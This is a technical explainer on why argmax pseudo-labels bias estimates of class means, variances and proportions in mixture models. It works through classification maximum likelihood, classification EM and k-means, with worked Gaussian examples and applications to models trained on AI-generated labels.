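# Hard Pseudo-Labels and Bias: Classification Maximum Likelihood and Models Trained on AI-Generated Labels

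## Missing labels and three ways to fill them in

A pseudo-label is a label that a model supplies and that developers use as training data in place of a human annotation. The practice is common because human labels are expensive, while unlabelled recordings, images and documents are cheap. Suppose that one model (the labeller) labels a million examples, and that its developers train the next model (the student) on those labels as if people had written them. If the million grew to a billion, would the student's errors shrink towards zero, or would some stay the same size however much data there was? Statisticians answered a version of this question in the 1970s. They showed that, for a simple family of models, giving each example its single most probable class leaves errors that no amount of data removes.

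Speech recognition now uses pseudo-labels on a large scale. According to its model card, OpenAI's *Whisper large-v3* was trained on 1 million hours of weakly labelled audio and 4 million hours transcribed by its predecessor, Whisper large-v2. It made 10% to 20% fewer errors than large-v2, so the method can work. Whisper large-v3 has in turn labelled audio for other models. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) lists it among several systems that supplied pseudo-labels for Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR's training audio, and the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) says an earlier Qwen recogniser was trained on about 40 million hours of pseudo-labelled speech.

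Similar chains exist for text. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) had several large language models describe documents by 18 properties, such as educational value and commercial bias, and trained small models on the answers. The largest of the small models produced over three billion document annotations, which developers can use to choose training data for further language models. Its test score of 0.779 measures agreement with another model, Gemini-3-Pro, so an error that the two models share would not lower it.

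### A population with two classes

A transcript is a long string of words, and the statistics are easier to follow with a single label that takes one of two values. Let a fraction π₁ of a population belong to class 1 and the remaining fraction π₂ to class 2. These fractions are the class proportions. Each example has measurable features x, which follow the distribution f₁(x) within class 1 and f₂(x) within class 2. An observer who sees the features without the labels sees the mixture of the two:

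p(x) = π₁ f₁(x) + π₂ f₂(x)

In the running example, class 1 makes up 80% of the population and class 2 the other 20%. A single number x follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution in each class, with mean 0 in class 1, mean 2 in class 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in both. The separation Δ, the distance between the class means in standard deviations, is 2.

The posterior probability of class 1 is the probability that an example belongs to it, given its features. Bayes' rule supplies it:

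τ₁(x) = π₁ f₁(x) / (π₁ f₁(x) + π₂ f₂(x))

At x = 1.27 this comes to 0.7 because class 1 is four times as common, even though the point is nearer to the mean of class 2. The decision boundary is the feature value at which the posterior probability passes one half and the predicted class changes. Here it lies at about 1.69, well to the right of the midpoint between the means. *Estimation of Classification Rules from Partially Classified Data* (McLachlan and Ahfock, 2020) gives the general formula for the boundary, which combines the class means, the spread within the classes and the logarithm of π₁/π₂. An error in any of these can move the boundary, but errors in several can cancel out.

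In practice, a statistician has to estimate the means, spreads and proportions. The likelihood of a set of parameter values is the probability density that the model assigns to the observed data under those values. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the values that make it greatest. If the labels are known, an example x from class i contributes log(πᵢ fᵢ(x)) to the log-likelihood. If they are missing, one option is mixture maximum likelihood, which sums over both classes, so that each example contributes log(π₁ f₁(x) + π₂ f₂(x)).

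Any estimate from a finite sample is somewhat off. An estimate of class 2's 20% share from 100 correctly labelled examples will typically be off by about 4 percentage points, and one from a million examples by about 0.04. An estimate is consistent if it approaches the true value as the sample grows without limit. An inconsistent estimate does not, though it may well settle on a wrong value as data accumulate and look very precise.

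### Soft, sampled and argmax labels

Suppose the labeller has the correct posterior probabilities for the example at x = 1.27, which are 0.7 for class 1 and 0.3 for class 2. It can fill in the missing label in three ways. The table shows the results of each for a thousand examples with the same features.

| Kind of label | What the student receives for each example | Totals for classes 1 and 2 over 1,000 examples | Expected share correct |
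|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | both probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3 | 700 and 300 | does not apply |
| Sampled | one class, drawn at random with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 | about 700 and 300 | 58% |
| Argmax | class 1 every time | 1,000 and 0 | 70% |

Sampled and argmax labels look identical in a data file. Both are one-hot, with a 1 for one class and a 0 for every other, so the usual term "hard label" can refer to either. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2013), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Hard and Soft Assignment Methods for Clustering*, first use "hard" only for the winner-take-all rule, but a few pages later they also use it for random assignment. The ambiguity matters because the two kinds of label have quite different statistical effects.

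An example with features x occurs with density p(x), and a labeller that samples its labels assigns it class i with probability τᵢ(x). The pair therefore has density p(x) τᵢ(x), which equals πᵢ fᵢ(x) by the definition of the posterior. This is the density of such pairs in the population, so sampled labels reproduce the true joint distribution of features and labels, and no statistical test could distinguish the resulting dataset from one with true labels. With argmax labels, the density of the pair is p(x) on one side of the boundary and zero on the other. In the running example, the student's "class 2" contains every example above 1.69, including members of class 1, and none below.

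The less accurate labels, at 58% against 70%, are the more faithful ones, which may seem odd. Statisticians face the same tradeoff when they fill gaps in survey or medical data. A simulation in *Imputation is not prediction*, a section of Stef van Buuren's textbook on missing data, fills the gaps in one variable either with the best prediction or with a prediction plus random noise. The best predictions are closer to the deleted values, with a root-mean-square error of 0.725 against 1.025, but they bias the estimates in the later analysis because using them treats uncertain values as known.

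Soft and sampled labels give the same loss on average, provided the labeller stays fixed while the student learns. Most classifiers learn by minimising log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. The average of that loss over random draws with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 is exactly the loss for the soft label. Sampling only adds noise, which evens out over many examples. Kearns and colleagues also examined the case in which the same two densities make the random assignments and are adjusted to lower the resulting loss. The outcome then differs sharply from that of soft assignment, although the algebra is similar.

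So far we have assumed that the labeller's posterior is correct. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) bounds the error when it is only approximately correct, using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the labeller's probabilities are within δ of the truth by this measure, a dataset with sampled labels is also within δ of the true joint distribution. Argmax labels have no such guarantee. The labeller in the table has δ = 0, but its argmax labels still change the counts from 700 and 300 to 1,000 and 0.

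### Describing the features or predicting the label

How much a wrong joint distribution harms the student depends on what the student learns from it. A generative model describes the distribution of features within each class, f₁ and f₂, and the class proportions, then computes the posterior with Bayes' rule. A discriminative model describes only the distribution of the label given the features.

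*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches for guard models, the classifiers that screen a chatbot's prompts and replies for harmful content. Existing guards are discriminative and estimate the probability of "unsafe" given the text. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, estimates how probable the text is given each label, "safe" or "unsafe", and picks the label that makes the text more probable. Its training combines a generative objective with an ordinary classification loss. Comparing these probabilities doesn't account for how common each class is, so the class proportions have to be added separately. LLaDA-Guard uses a log-likelihood difference of zero as its cut-off, which assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If one text in a hundred were unsafe, Bayes' rule would put the cut-off at log 99, or about 4.6.

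The same tests give a rough idea of how far off real posteriors are. Expected calibration error is roughly the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Lek and colleagues report an error of 0.0875 for LLaDA-Guard and 0.1384 for the discriminative Qwen3Guard. Gaps of around ten percentage points are large enough to matter for sampled labels too. Sampled labels become more like argmax labels as the labeller becomes more overconfident.

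When trained on the argmax labels from the running example, a generative student fits one curve to all the points below 1.69 and another to all the points above. Neither group has the same distribution as the class it represents. A discriminative student with enough data and flexibility finds the correct boundary at 1.69, but it also learns to give class 1 a probability near 1 at x = 1.27, where the true probability is 0.7. Many of the classifiers that developers now train on pseudo-labels are discriminative, so the result from the 1970s, which concerns generative models, does not automatically apply to them.

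### From bootstraps to pseudo-labels

Self-training means labelling data with a model, retraining the model on those labels, and repeating. *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers* (Takahashi, 2022) traces it to work by Scudder in 1965. In 1966 the statistician C. A. B. Smith described a version of it in a discussion at the Royal Statistical Society, which McLachlan and Ahfock quote. If the distribution of unlabelled measurements has two humps, one splits the measurements at the low point between the humps, calculates a classification rule from the two groups, uses the rule to get a better division, and repeats. Smith called this "lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps" and knew of no theory that described what it would do.

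In 1968, Hartley and Rao proposed treating the missing labels as unknown parameters and choosing them together with the other parameters to maximise the joint likelihood. This is called classification maximum likelihood, or CML. It maximises the sum of log(πᵢ fᵢ(x)) over all examples, where the class i is also chosen for each example. For any given means, spreads and proportions, the best choice of i is the class with the larger πᵢ fᵢ(x), which is the most probable class. CML therefore always ends with argmax labels. Loog (2015) points out in *Contrastive Pessimistic Likelihood Estimation for Semi-Supervised Classification* that a direct search is infeasible because the number of possible labellings grows exponentially with the number of examples. A hundred examples in two classes allow about 10³⁰ labellings.

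Geoffrey McLachlan took up Smith's suggestion in 1975, and Loog considers him probably the first to apply the full loop of labelling and retraining as a practical substitute for Hartley and Rao's search. McLachlan added a small number of correctly labelled examples to make the error rate calculable, and showed that for two equally common normal classes, repeated relabelling reduces it to the best possible value. Attention soon moved to the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dempster, Laird and Rubin published in 1977. EM alternates between computing soft labels and refitting the model to them, moving towards a maximum of the mixture likelihood. McLachlan and Ahfock note that replacing EM's fractional assignments with outright ones gives the CML procedure. Loog warns that both EM and self-training can get much worse as unlabelled data accumulate, often because the assumed family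 of distributions does not fit the data.

*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) introduced the term "pseudo-label" to deep learning. Its method gives each unlabelled image the class with the highest predicted probability, treats that class as the true label, and recalculates it every time the network's weights are updated. The unlabelled images start with no weight in the loss, and their weight increases during training. With 600 labelled handwritten digits, adding 60,000 unlabelled ones cut the error rate from 8.57% to 5.03%. The labelled set contained equal numbers of each digit, which avoided the difficulty of unequal class proportions. The term has since broadened, and *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) applies it to discrete targets, to soft targets, and to rewards that a model derives from its own predictions.

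### Three things that can be biased

Lee counted misclassified digits, while the statisticians examined whether estimated means and proportions approach their true values. A method can do well on one measure and poorly on the other, because "bias" may refer to the component parameters (the means and spreads of f₁ and f₂), the class shares (how much of the data each class receives), or the decision boundary.

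An experiment by Kearns and colleagues shows how winner-take-all assignment differs from the other two methods. They drew 10,000 points from two equally common normal classes with means of −2 and 2 and standard deviations of 1.5, and started winner-take-all assignment from these true values. After eight rounds, the means had moved to −2.130 and 2.131, and the standard deviations had fallen to 1.338 and 1.301. The estimates shifted because cutting the data at zero removes the tail of each class that crosses zero and replaces it with the other class's tail. Sampling error is too small to explain the shift in the means, since each is estimated from about 5,000 points and has a standard error below 0.02. Each class still held half the data, and the boundary stayed at zero because the two means had moved symmetrically. McLachlan and Ahfock write that CML is inconsistent "except in special cases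 like" equal class proportions. This experiment suggests that the exception applies to the boundary but not to the means.

In the 80/20 example, a labeller with correct parameters has the best possible boundary, at 1.69. Its argmax labels still put only 16% of the population in class 2, although 20% belongs there. A student that copied this boundary would classify new examples as well as any rule can, but counting its labels would underestimate the share of class 2 by a fifth, and more examples would not remove the error.

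## How winner-take-all assignment makes maximum likelihood inconsistent

In its purest form the problem has no trusted labels at all. A statistician sees the features of N examples and has to work out the two classes from them. Mixture maximum likelihood maximises

ℓ = sum of log(π₁ f₁(x) + π₂ f₂(x)) over all N examples.

CML commits each example to a single class i. It comes in two versions, which Auffray (2018), in *A variational interpretation of classification EM*, sets side by side:

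C₁ = sum of log fᵢ(x)

C₂ = sum of log(πᵢ fᵢ(x))

C₂ is the criterion described earlier, and C₁ is the same criterion without the class proportions. If N₁ examples are assigned to class 1 and N₂ to class 2, then C₂ = C₁ + N₁ log π₁ + N₂ log π₂. When both proportions are fixed at one half, the two criteria differ only by a constant, −N log 2, where N is the total number of examples. Anyone who uses C₁ is therefore implicitly assuming that the classes are equally common.

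### Two algorithms that differ in one step

EM climbs the mixture likelihood ℓ. A variant called classification EM, which Celeux and Govaert described in 1992, climbs C₂.

| Step | EM | Classification EM |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Guess the proportions, means and variances | The same |
| Expectation | Compute every example's posterior probabilities from the current values | The same |
| Classification | None | Give each example wholly to its most probable class |
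| Maximisation | New mean of a class: the average of all examples, weighted by their posterior for that class. New proportion: the average posterior | New mean: the plain average of the examples in the class. New proportion: the fraction of examples in it |
| Stop | When ℓ no longer rises | When C₂ no longer rises |

Both algorithms update the variances in the same way as the means. In classification EM, neither the classification step nor the maximisation step can lower C₂. The first gives each example the label with the larger πᵢ fᵢ(x), and the second picks the best parameters for those labels. Auffray notes that the algorithm must converge after a finite number of rounds, since N examples have only finitely many labellings. Celeux (2018) adds, in the handbook chapter *EM Methods for Finite Mixtures*, that it usually converges quickly, but that the solution it reaches can depend heavily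 on the starting guess.

The widely used k-means clustering algorithm is a special case of this algorithm. Suppose that the features are numeric, that every class is normal with a variance of 1 in each direction and no correlations, and that the criterion is C₁. Then log fᵢ(x) is a constant minus half the squared distance from x to the mean of class i, so maximising C₁ means assigning each example to the nearest mean and moving each mean to the average of its examples.

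### Cutting overlapping classes in two

Suppose both algorithms start from the true parameters, with unlimited data. EM stays there. Its new mean for class i is the average of x weighted by τᵢ(x), which equals the mean of fᵢ because p(x) τᵢ(x) = πᵢ fᵢ(x). In classification EM, the weight for class i is 1 on its side of the decision boundary and 0 on the other. The new mean is therefore the average of all the data on that side, whichever class they came from, and this generally differs from the mean of the class.

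A balanced example shows the size of the bias. Half the population follows a normal distribution with mean −1 and half a normal distribution with mean 1, both with variance 1. The separation is 2, as in the 80/20 example, but here the boundary lies at 0 by symmetry. About 16% of each class falls on the wrong side of the boundary and is assigned to the other class. The upper-class members assigned to the lower class average −0.53, and the equal number of lower-class members that replace them average +0.53. Replacing 16% of the upper class with members that are 1.05 higher on average raises its mean by 0.17, so the estimate is 1.17 instead of the true value of 1. By symmetry, the estimate for the lower class is −1.17.

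The estimated variance falls below its true value of 1. On each side of the cut, the average of x² is 2, the same as in the whole population, and subtracting the squared mean, 1.17², leaves 0.64. In the next round the boundary is still at 0 and every example keeps its label, so the algorithm stops. It started from the true parameters and settled on the wrong ones after a single step.

The general formula comes from Serov, Balanov and Bendory (2026), in *The Interplay of Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Variance Misspecification in Gaussian Mixtures*. For two equally common normal classes with means −m and m and standard deviation σ, they show that the upper mean tends to

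m erf(m / (σ√2)) + σ √(2/π) exp(−m² / (2σ²)),

where erf(m / (σ√2)) is the probability that a normal variable lies within m of its own mean. For m = σ = 1 the two terms are 0.683 and 0.484. The formula also accounts for the shift in the experiment by Kearns and colleagues: it predicts means of ±2.127, and they measured −2.130 and 2.131.

Changing only the classification step is enough to fix the inconsistency. Stochastic EM (Celeux and Diebolt, 1985) samples labels, then refits the model exactly as classification EM does. Its estimates never settle because each round samples new labels. But Celeux reports that they fluctuate around a point close to the mixture maximum likelihood estimate, and that under standard conditions their distance from the true values shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

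### How severe the error is

F. H. C. Marriott had established the asymptotic bias for normal classes by 1975. Bryant and Williamson (1978) showed more generally, in *Asymptotic-Behavior of Classification Maximum Likelihood Estimates*, that estimates remain biased in the limit when the maximisation assigns each observation entirely to one class. They gave numerical examples for normal classes and for a problem in genetics. They found that the biases can apparently be severe, but that it "seems difficult" to say simply when they will be.

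The table applies the formula above to two equally common normal classes with the same variance, at several separations. The true standard deviation is 1. The last column gives the separation that a statistician would calculate from the estimated means and variance.

| True separation Δ | Argmax labels that are wrong | True means | Estimated means | Estimated variance (truth: 1) | Separation according to the estimates |
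|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | ±0.80 | 0.36 | 2.65 |
| 1 | 31% | ±0.5 | ±0.90 | 0.45 | 2.68 |
| 2 | 16% | ±1 | ±1.17 | 0.64 | 2.92 |
| 3 | 6.7% | ±1.5 | ±1.56 | 0.82 | 3.44 |
| 4 | 2.3% | ±2 | ±2.02 | 0.93 | 4.18 |
| 6 | 0.1% | ±3 | ±3.00 | 0.995 | 6.02 |

At a separation of 4 the error in the means is under 1%, and at 6 it is negligible. Serov and colleagues prove more generally that, for any number of equally common classes with the same spherical spread, the squared error of the means falls exponentially as the squared ratio of separation to standard deviation grows. When the noise is much larger than the differences between the classes, the squared error instead grows at least in proportion to the noise variance.

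The last column is more troubling because the error can't be detected from the estimates. The first row has only one population, but cutting it at its mean produces two "classes" that appear to be 2.65 standard deviations apart. Real separations of 1 and 2 give almost the same figure. Using the estimates to calculate the share of wrong labels would give 9% in the first row, where the true share is 50%, and 7% in the third, where it is 16%. The overlap in the fitted model is therefore a poor guide to whether the real classes were far enough apart for argmax labels to be safe.

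Serov and colleagues split the expected squared error into a part that shrinks like 1/N and a floor that does not depend on N, so more data helps only up to a point. In the balanced example with a separation of 2, the floor is the larger part after at most a few hundred examples. They also simulated the problem with two images of 15 by 15 pixels under varying amounts of noise. They started k-means from the true images, so a bad starting guess could not explain its error. In strong noise, the k-means error stopped falling however many noisy copies they added, while the error of EM kept falling.

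EM had the correct noise variance in that simulation, and its advantage depends on having it. Serov and colleagues treat argmax assignment as the extreme case of a milder mistake, in which the model assumes a variance that is too small. The assumed classes then overlap less than the real ones, so the posteriors are too close to 0 and 1, and in strong noise the means stay wrong at any sample size, even though every label is soft. As the assumed variance goes to zero, the soft labels turn into argmax labels. Soft labels from an overconfident model therefore lie between EM and CML, and in the simulations the error was already close to that of argmax labels at moderately small assumed variances. Assuming too large a variance can also cause errors. In the balanced example with a separation of 2, an assumed variance more than twice the true one can make the two estimated means merge at 0.

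Inconsistency concerns large samples. In small ones, mixture maximum likelihood can be substantially biased when the classes overlap, because a few outliers in the tail of one class can pull the estimates of another, as Langevin (2026) shows in *Bias-Reduced Estimation of Finite Mixtures*. That bias fades as the sample grows. Langevin also finds that a form of CML does better if the share of misclassified examples goes to zero, but the balanced example cannot meet this condition because 16% of its labels are wrong at every sample size.

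### Labels treated as parameters

Maximum likelihood is normally consistent. *On Jointly Estimating Parameters and Missing Data by Maximizing the Complete-Data Likelihood* (Little and Rubin, 1982) explains why this guarantee does not extend to the two CML criteria, even though they look like likelihoods. A mean or a proportion is a fixed unknown number, and every new example adds evidence about it. CML estimates each missing label as if it were another such parameter, although it is a random variable. The number of unknowns therefore grows as fast as the sample, and the only direct evidence about each label is the example it belongs to. A billion more examples would give very precise estimates of the means but leave the class of a point at x = 0 as uncertain as before. The correct likelihood sums over the missing labels, which gives ℓ.

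Their simplest illustration has no classes. Someone draws N measurements from a normal distribution and loses all but n of them at random. Maximising the joint likelihood over the parameters and the missing values fills every gap with the average of the surviving measurements, because that is the most probable value. The estimated mean is correct, but the filled gaps add nothing to the spread, so the estimated variance is the ordinary estimate multiplied by n/N. If half the measurements are missing, the method halves the variance, however large N is.

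In this case a statistician who knew n and N could correct the variance by multiplying it by N/n. Agricultural researchers did something similar when they lost some plots of a field trial. Filling in the lost yields by the joint method gives the right estimates of the treatment effects, and Little and Rubin note that descriptions of the method openly include a correction to the residual variance. But they also give examples in which the estimate of interest is itself wrong. Suppose that the lifetimes of light bulbs follow an exponential distribution and that a test ends while some bulbs are still burning. The most probable lifetime for such a bulb is the shortest one possible, so the joint method treats it as having failed at the moment the test ended. If n of the N bulbs failed during the test, the estimated average lifetime is n/N times what it should be. For example, if 40% of the bulbs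 outlast the test, the estimate is 60% of the correct value.

The bias in these examples disappears only if the missing fraction goes to zero as the sample grows. Little and Rubin call that a trivial kind of large-sample theory and think it more relevant to hold the fraction fixed. In clustering, every label is missing, so the fraction is always one. A developer who keeps adding machine-labelled examples to a fixed number of human-labelled ones pushes the fraction towards one.

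Little and Rubin allow missing values to be treated as fixed unknowns when there is no obvious distribution for them, as when an experimenter chose settings but failed to record them. If the labels are treated this way, C₁ is a proper likelihood, but maximising it still isn't guaranteed to give consistent estimates. C₂ is harder to defend because it includes a distribution for the labels, given by π₁ and π₂, yet is still maximised over the labels.

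The difference between the two approaches has an exact form, which Celeux uses to derive EM. By the definition of the posterior, log(πᵢ fᵢ(x)) equals log p(x) + log τᵢ(x). Summing over the examples, with each one in its most probable class, gives

C₂ = ℓ + sum of log(largest posterior probability of each example).

The added term is zero if the model assigns every example to a class with probability 1 and negative otherwise, so CML maximises the mixture likelihood plus a term that favours confident assignments. With unlimited data, ℓ is greatest at the true parameters, and a small step away from them barely lowers it. If that step makes the classes look more distinct, the added term rises by more than ℓ falls, so the CML maximum lies away from the true parameters. In the balanced example, this moves the means apart and reduces the variance, the two errors calculated above. At x = 0.5, the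 true posterior probability of the upper class is 0.73, but the fitted model gives 0.86.

### The cost of naming a class

Information theory gives another way to see the same fault. A good code uses −log₂ P bits for an event of probability P, so the model that fits the data best also allows the shortest message describing them. Wallace and Boulton built a clustering program called Snob on this principle in 1968. In its first version, the message contained each example's class, followed by its measurements in a code suited to that class. Allison's web page *Mixtures* calls this definite assignment. Apart from the bits needed to encode the parameters, the length of such a message is −C₂ measured in bits, so the shortest message is the CML solution.

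The page uses the same balanced example, with means of −1 and 1. A measurement at x = 0 is equally likely to belong to either class and takes the same number of bits to encode under either, but definite assignment uses one more bit to name a class, which the receiver doesn't need. Fractional assignment, the counterpart of EM's soft labels, adds the two classes' probabilities. This doubles the probability of the measurement and shortens the message by that bit. Definite assignment wastes less on measurements far from 0, because one class is so improbable there that adding its probability changes little.

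According to *Mixtures*, definite assignment may fail to find two classes that lie close together, however much data there is. The balanced example is such a case. A single normal class with mean 0 and variance 2 can describe the whole population. Splitting it at 0 reduces the variance from 2 to 0.64, which saves 0.82 bits per example, but stating each example's class takes 1 bit. The split therefore makes the message longer by about 0.18 bits per example, and the total excess grows with the sample. With equal proportions, a split at the midpoint shortens the message only if the true means are more than about three standard deviations apart. Fractional assignment describes the data with 0.014 fewer bits per example than the single class does. Over a million examples, that saves about 14,000 bits, far more than are needed to state a second mean and a proportion.

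The two CML criteria therefore have different maxima on the balanced example. C₁, which fixes the proportions at one half, is greatest at the means of ±1.17. C₂ has only a local maximum there, and classification EM converges to it when started from the true parameters. C₂ is higher when all the examples are in one class, which gives estimated proportions of 100% and 0% even though the two classes are equally common.

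## What unequal class proportions add to the bias

McLachlan and Ahfock say that CML is inconsistent except when the class proportions are equal, and they apply this exception to all the parameters. That is too broad, since the estimated means in the balanced example converge to ±1.17 instead of ±1. Equal proportions can protect the decision boundary from bias, but how well they do so depends on whether the statistician uses C₁, which leaves the proportions out, or C₂, which includes them.

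### What equal proportions protect

Under C₁ with equal class variances, the boundary always lies halfway between the two estimated means. In the balanced example, the means move apart by equal amounts, so a boundary that starts at 0 stays there.

A misplaced boundary also moves back toward the correct position. With unlimited data, a boundary at 0.10 moves to 0.056 in one round, and each later round removes a similar fraction of the remaining error. McLachlan's 1975 result describes this recovery, but it assumes that the class proportions are equal and that the statistician knows they are.

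C₂ estimates the class proportions from the labels it assigns. A boundary at 0.10 puts 52.4% of the population in the lower class, and that larger share pushes the next boundary to the right, so it moves back only to 0.083. If the boundary starts more than about 1.2 from the centre, it doesn't move back at all, and one class ends up empty. C₂ is higher with one class empty, averaging −1.77 per example, than with the symmetric split, where it averages −1.89.

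Symmetry also requires equal spreads. Two equally common classes with different spreads are not mirror images, so the boundary between them is not guaranteed to be correct. The boundary is exactly right if the classes are equally common and have the same shape, and if the method either fixes the proportions at one half or starts close enough to the symmetric split.

### Assuming equal proportions when the truth is 80/20

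The running example has an 80% class and a 20% class, two standard deviations apart. Shifting it one unit to the left makes it easier to compare with the balanced example. After the shift, 80% of the population follows a normal distribution with mean −1 and 20% follows one with mean 1, both with variance 1. The correct boundary is half the logarithm of 4, or 0.69. A classifier that uses this boundary gets 11% of examples wrong, the lowest error rate possible.

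Suppose a statistician starts C₁ from the true means, with unlimited data. The criterion treats the classes as equally common, so the first boundary is at 0, already too far to the left. The upper group, above this boundary, contains 30% of the population, and 43% of that group belongs to the larger class. The new means are −1.25 and 0.96, so the next boundary is their midpoint, −0.15. The one after that is −0.24. Each move brings more of the larger class into the upper group and lowers that group's mean further.

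The process stops at about −0.39, with estimated means of −1.44 and 0.65. The minority label now covers 40% of the population, twice the minority class's true share, and more than half of the examples with that label belong to the majority class. The labels are wrong for 23% of examples, compared with 20% for a classifier that always answers "class 1".

Consistent with this, *Contribution de la classification automatique à la fouille de données* (Jollois, 2003) notes that, in practice, maximising the criterion without proportions tends to produce classes of similar size. In 1981, M. J. Symons proposed adding the term for the proportions, which turns C₁ into C₂. This correction works when the classes are well separated.

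### Learning the proportions from the labels

With a common variance s² and estimated means m₁ and m₂, C₂ places the boundary at

(m₁ + m₂)/2 + s² log(π₁/π₂) / (m₂ − m₁).

At the true parameters, the midpoint is 0 and the second term is 0.69. The table shows four rounds of classification EM, the algorithm that climbs C₂, starting from those parameters.

| Boundary used for the labels | Share of class 2 | Estimated means | Estimated variance | Next boundary |
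|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 16.0% | −1.00 and 1.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.78 | 14.8% | −0.97 and 1.56 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 0.87 | 13.5% | −0.95 and 1.63 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 0.96 | 12.3% | −0.92 and 1.70 | 0.90 | 1.06 |

In the first row, 7.6% of the population belongs to class 2 but falls below 0.69, so it is labeled class 1. Only 3.6% belongs to class 1 but falls above 0.69 and is labeled class 2. Class 2 therefore loses about twice as many examples as it gains, and its share drops from 20% to 16%.

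The maximisation step then treats 16% as the true share of class 2. Assigning an example to a rarer class takes stronger evidence, so the boundary moves to the right, fewer examples qualify, and the next estimate of the share is lower still. These moves grow slightly from round to round, and the boundary keeps moving until class 2 is empty. In a finite sample this happens after a finite number of rounds, and a programmer has to decide what the algorithm does next. Faria and Soromenho (2010), in *Fitting mixtures of linear regressions*, use a version that drops any class with fewer than two members and continues with one class fewer.

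The starting guess was already correct, so a better one was not possible, and a worse one leads to the same final boundary. If classification EM starts from −0.39, the boundary obtained with C₁, it first moves in the right direction, to −0.28, but later continues past the correct value of 0.69.

The algorithm is increasing the criterion, as it is meant to. With the labels from the correct boundary and the best parameters for those labels, C₂ averages −1.75 per example. With everything in a single class of variance 1.64, it averages −1.67, which is higher. Splitting the population reduces the variance from 1.64 to 0.80, which raises the average by 0.36. But the term for the proportions, which adds the log of each example's class proportion, lowers it by 0.44.

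The same preference appears when statisticians use a criterion of this kind to choose the number of classes. Celeux, in *Different points of view for selecting a latent structure model*, describes one called ICL, which takes the joint likelihood of the features and their most probable labels and subtracts a penalty for the number of parameters. ICL favours models that divide the data with little ambiguity, and in simulations it can underestimate the number of classes when they are poorly separated. Celeux does not see this as simply a failure, because ICL is meant to find distinct clusters and two heavily overlapping classes may not be distinct in any useful sense. But if the goal is to estimate what share of a population belongs to each class, missing a class is still an error.

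The two criteria err in opposite directions on the same data. C₁ estimates the minority share at 40%, double its true value, and C₂ estimates it at zero. Averaging the two estimates gives the correct 20%, but only by luck. With a 70/30 population, the same average would be 21%, well below the true 30%.

### When the proportions are known

A statistician who knows the proportions from another source, such as a census or a carefully labelled random sample, can keep the term for the proportions in the criterion but fix it at the true values. In the 80/20 example, the boundary then moves much less. It goes from 0.693 to 0.692 in the first round and settles at 0.691.

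The labels still put 16% of the population in class 2, and the estimated mean of class 2 is still about 1.50 instead of 1. The errors in the means and the variance happen to cancel almost exactly in the formula for the boundary, so nearly all of the boundary's first move in the earlier runaway came from the wrong share.

The cancellation does not always hold. If the proportions are 90% and 10% and the classes are the same distance apart, the correct boundary is 1.10, but classification EM with the correct fixed proportions settles at 1.19. This error is modest and far better than losing the class. In these examples, fixing the proportions at their correct values gives the correct boundary when the proportions are equal and an approximately correct one when they are not.

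### How unequal and how far apart

Bryant and Williamson had no simple rule for when the bias is severe, but for two normal classes with a common variance, the large-sample calculation is short enough to repeat for several cases. In the table, the true means are on opposite sides of 0 and equally far from it, and both methods start from the true parameters. Each cell gives the final boundary and the share of the smaller class.

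| True proportions | Separation Δ | Correct boundary | C₁ (equal proportions assumed) | C₂ (proportions learned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 2 | 0 | 0, 50% | 0, 50% |
| 60/40 | 2 | 0.20 | −0.10, 46% | 0.22, 38% |
| 70/30 | 2 | 0.42 | −0.22, 42% | class vanishes |
| 80/20 | 2 | 0.69 | −0.39, 40% | class vanishes |
| 80/20 | 3 | 0.46 | −0.27, 28% | 0.54, 18% |
| 80/20 | 4 | 0.35 | −0.10, 22% | 0.36, 20% |

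The error of C₁ grows steadily as the proportions become less equal. At 60/40, C₂ puts the boundary only 0.02 from the correct one, but somewhere between 60/40 and 70/30 it loses the smaller class altogether. A developer who tested such a method on mildly unequal classes would have little warning of this.

The separation between the classes affects the result more than their proportions do. At Δ = 4, the first round of classification EM moves the boundary only from 0.347 to 0.354, and it converges to 0.358. The estimated share of class 2 is 19.7%, and its estimated mean is 2.06 instead of 2. The two-class solution also has the higher criterion value, −1.89 against −2.05. At Δ = 3 its advantage is narrow and the boundary is off by 0.08, but the share of wrong labels is still about 5%, the lowest possible. C₁ gets about 10% of labels wrong at Δ = 3 and 2.7% at Δ = 4, where the minimum is 1.7%.

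According to Bencheikh (1992), in *Classification automatique et modèles*, the bias of the classification approach becomes negligible only if the classes are well separated and their frequencies are of the same order. The calculations support this for C₁, which needs both conditions, but for C₂ separation matters more. With C₂, the 80/20 population at Δ = 4 has very little bias despite its unequal classes, while the means for the 50/50 population at Δ = 2 are 17% too far out. In summary, Celeux mentions only separation, saying that classification EM gives biased estimates but works when the classes are well separated. When they are not, Celeux suggests fitting the mixture with EM first and only then giving each example its most probable class, so that the labels cannot affect the estimates.

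### Soft and sampled labels on the same data

With unlimited data, ordinary EM stays at the true parameters if it starts there, whatever the class proportions. In the 80/20 example, at x = 0.5, just below the correct boundary, EM assigns 0.40 of an example to class 2, while an argmax label assigns it nothing. Over the whole population, EM's fractions for class 2 add up to exactly 20% of the examples. Sampled labels give the same share on average, although in a finite sample it drifts a little from round to round. Neither EM nor sampling is sure to reach the true parameters from a bad start.

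Mixture maximum likelihood is right in the limit, but it can need many unlabelled examples to get close. McLachlan and Ahfock reproduce figures for how efficiently it estimates the boundary from a completely unlabelled sample, compared with a fully labelled sample of the same size. Efficiency here is the ratio of the two excess error rates, meaning the errors beyond the unavoidable minimum. For an 80/20 population with Δ = 2, it is 0.067, so matching one labelled example takes about 15 unlabelled ones. The number of unlabelled examples falls to less than two at Δ = 4 and rises to about 400 at Δ = 1. Unequal proportions increase it somewhat, since equally common classes would need about 10 at Δ = 2.

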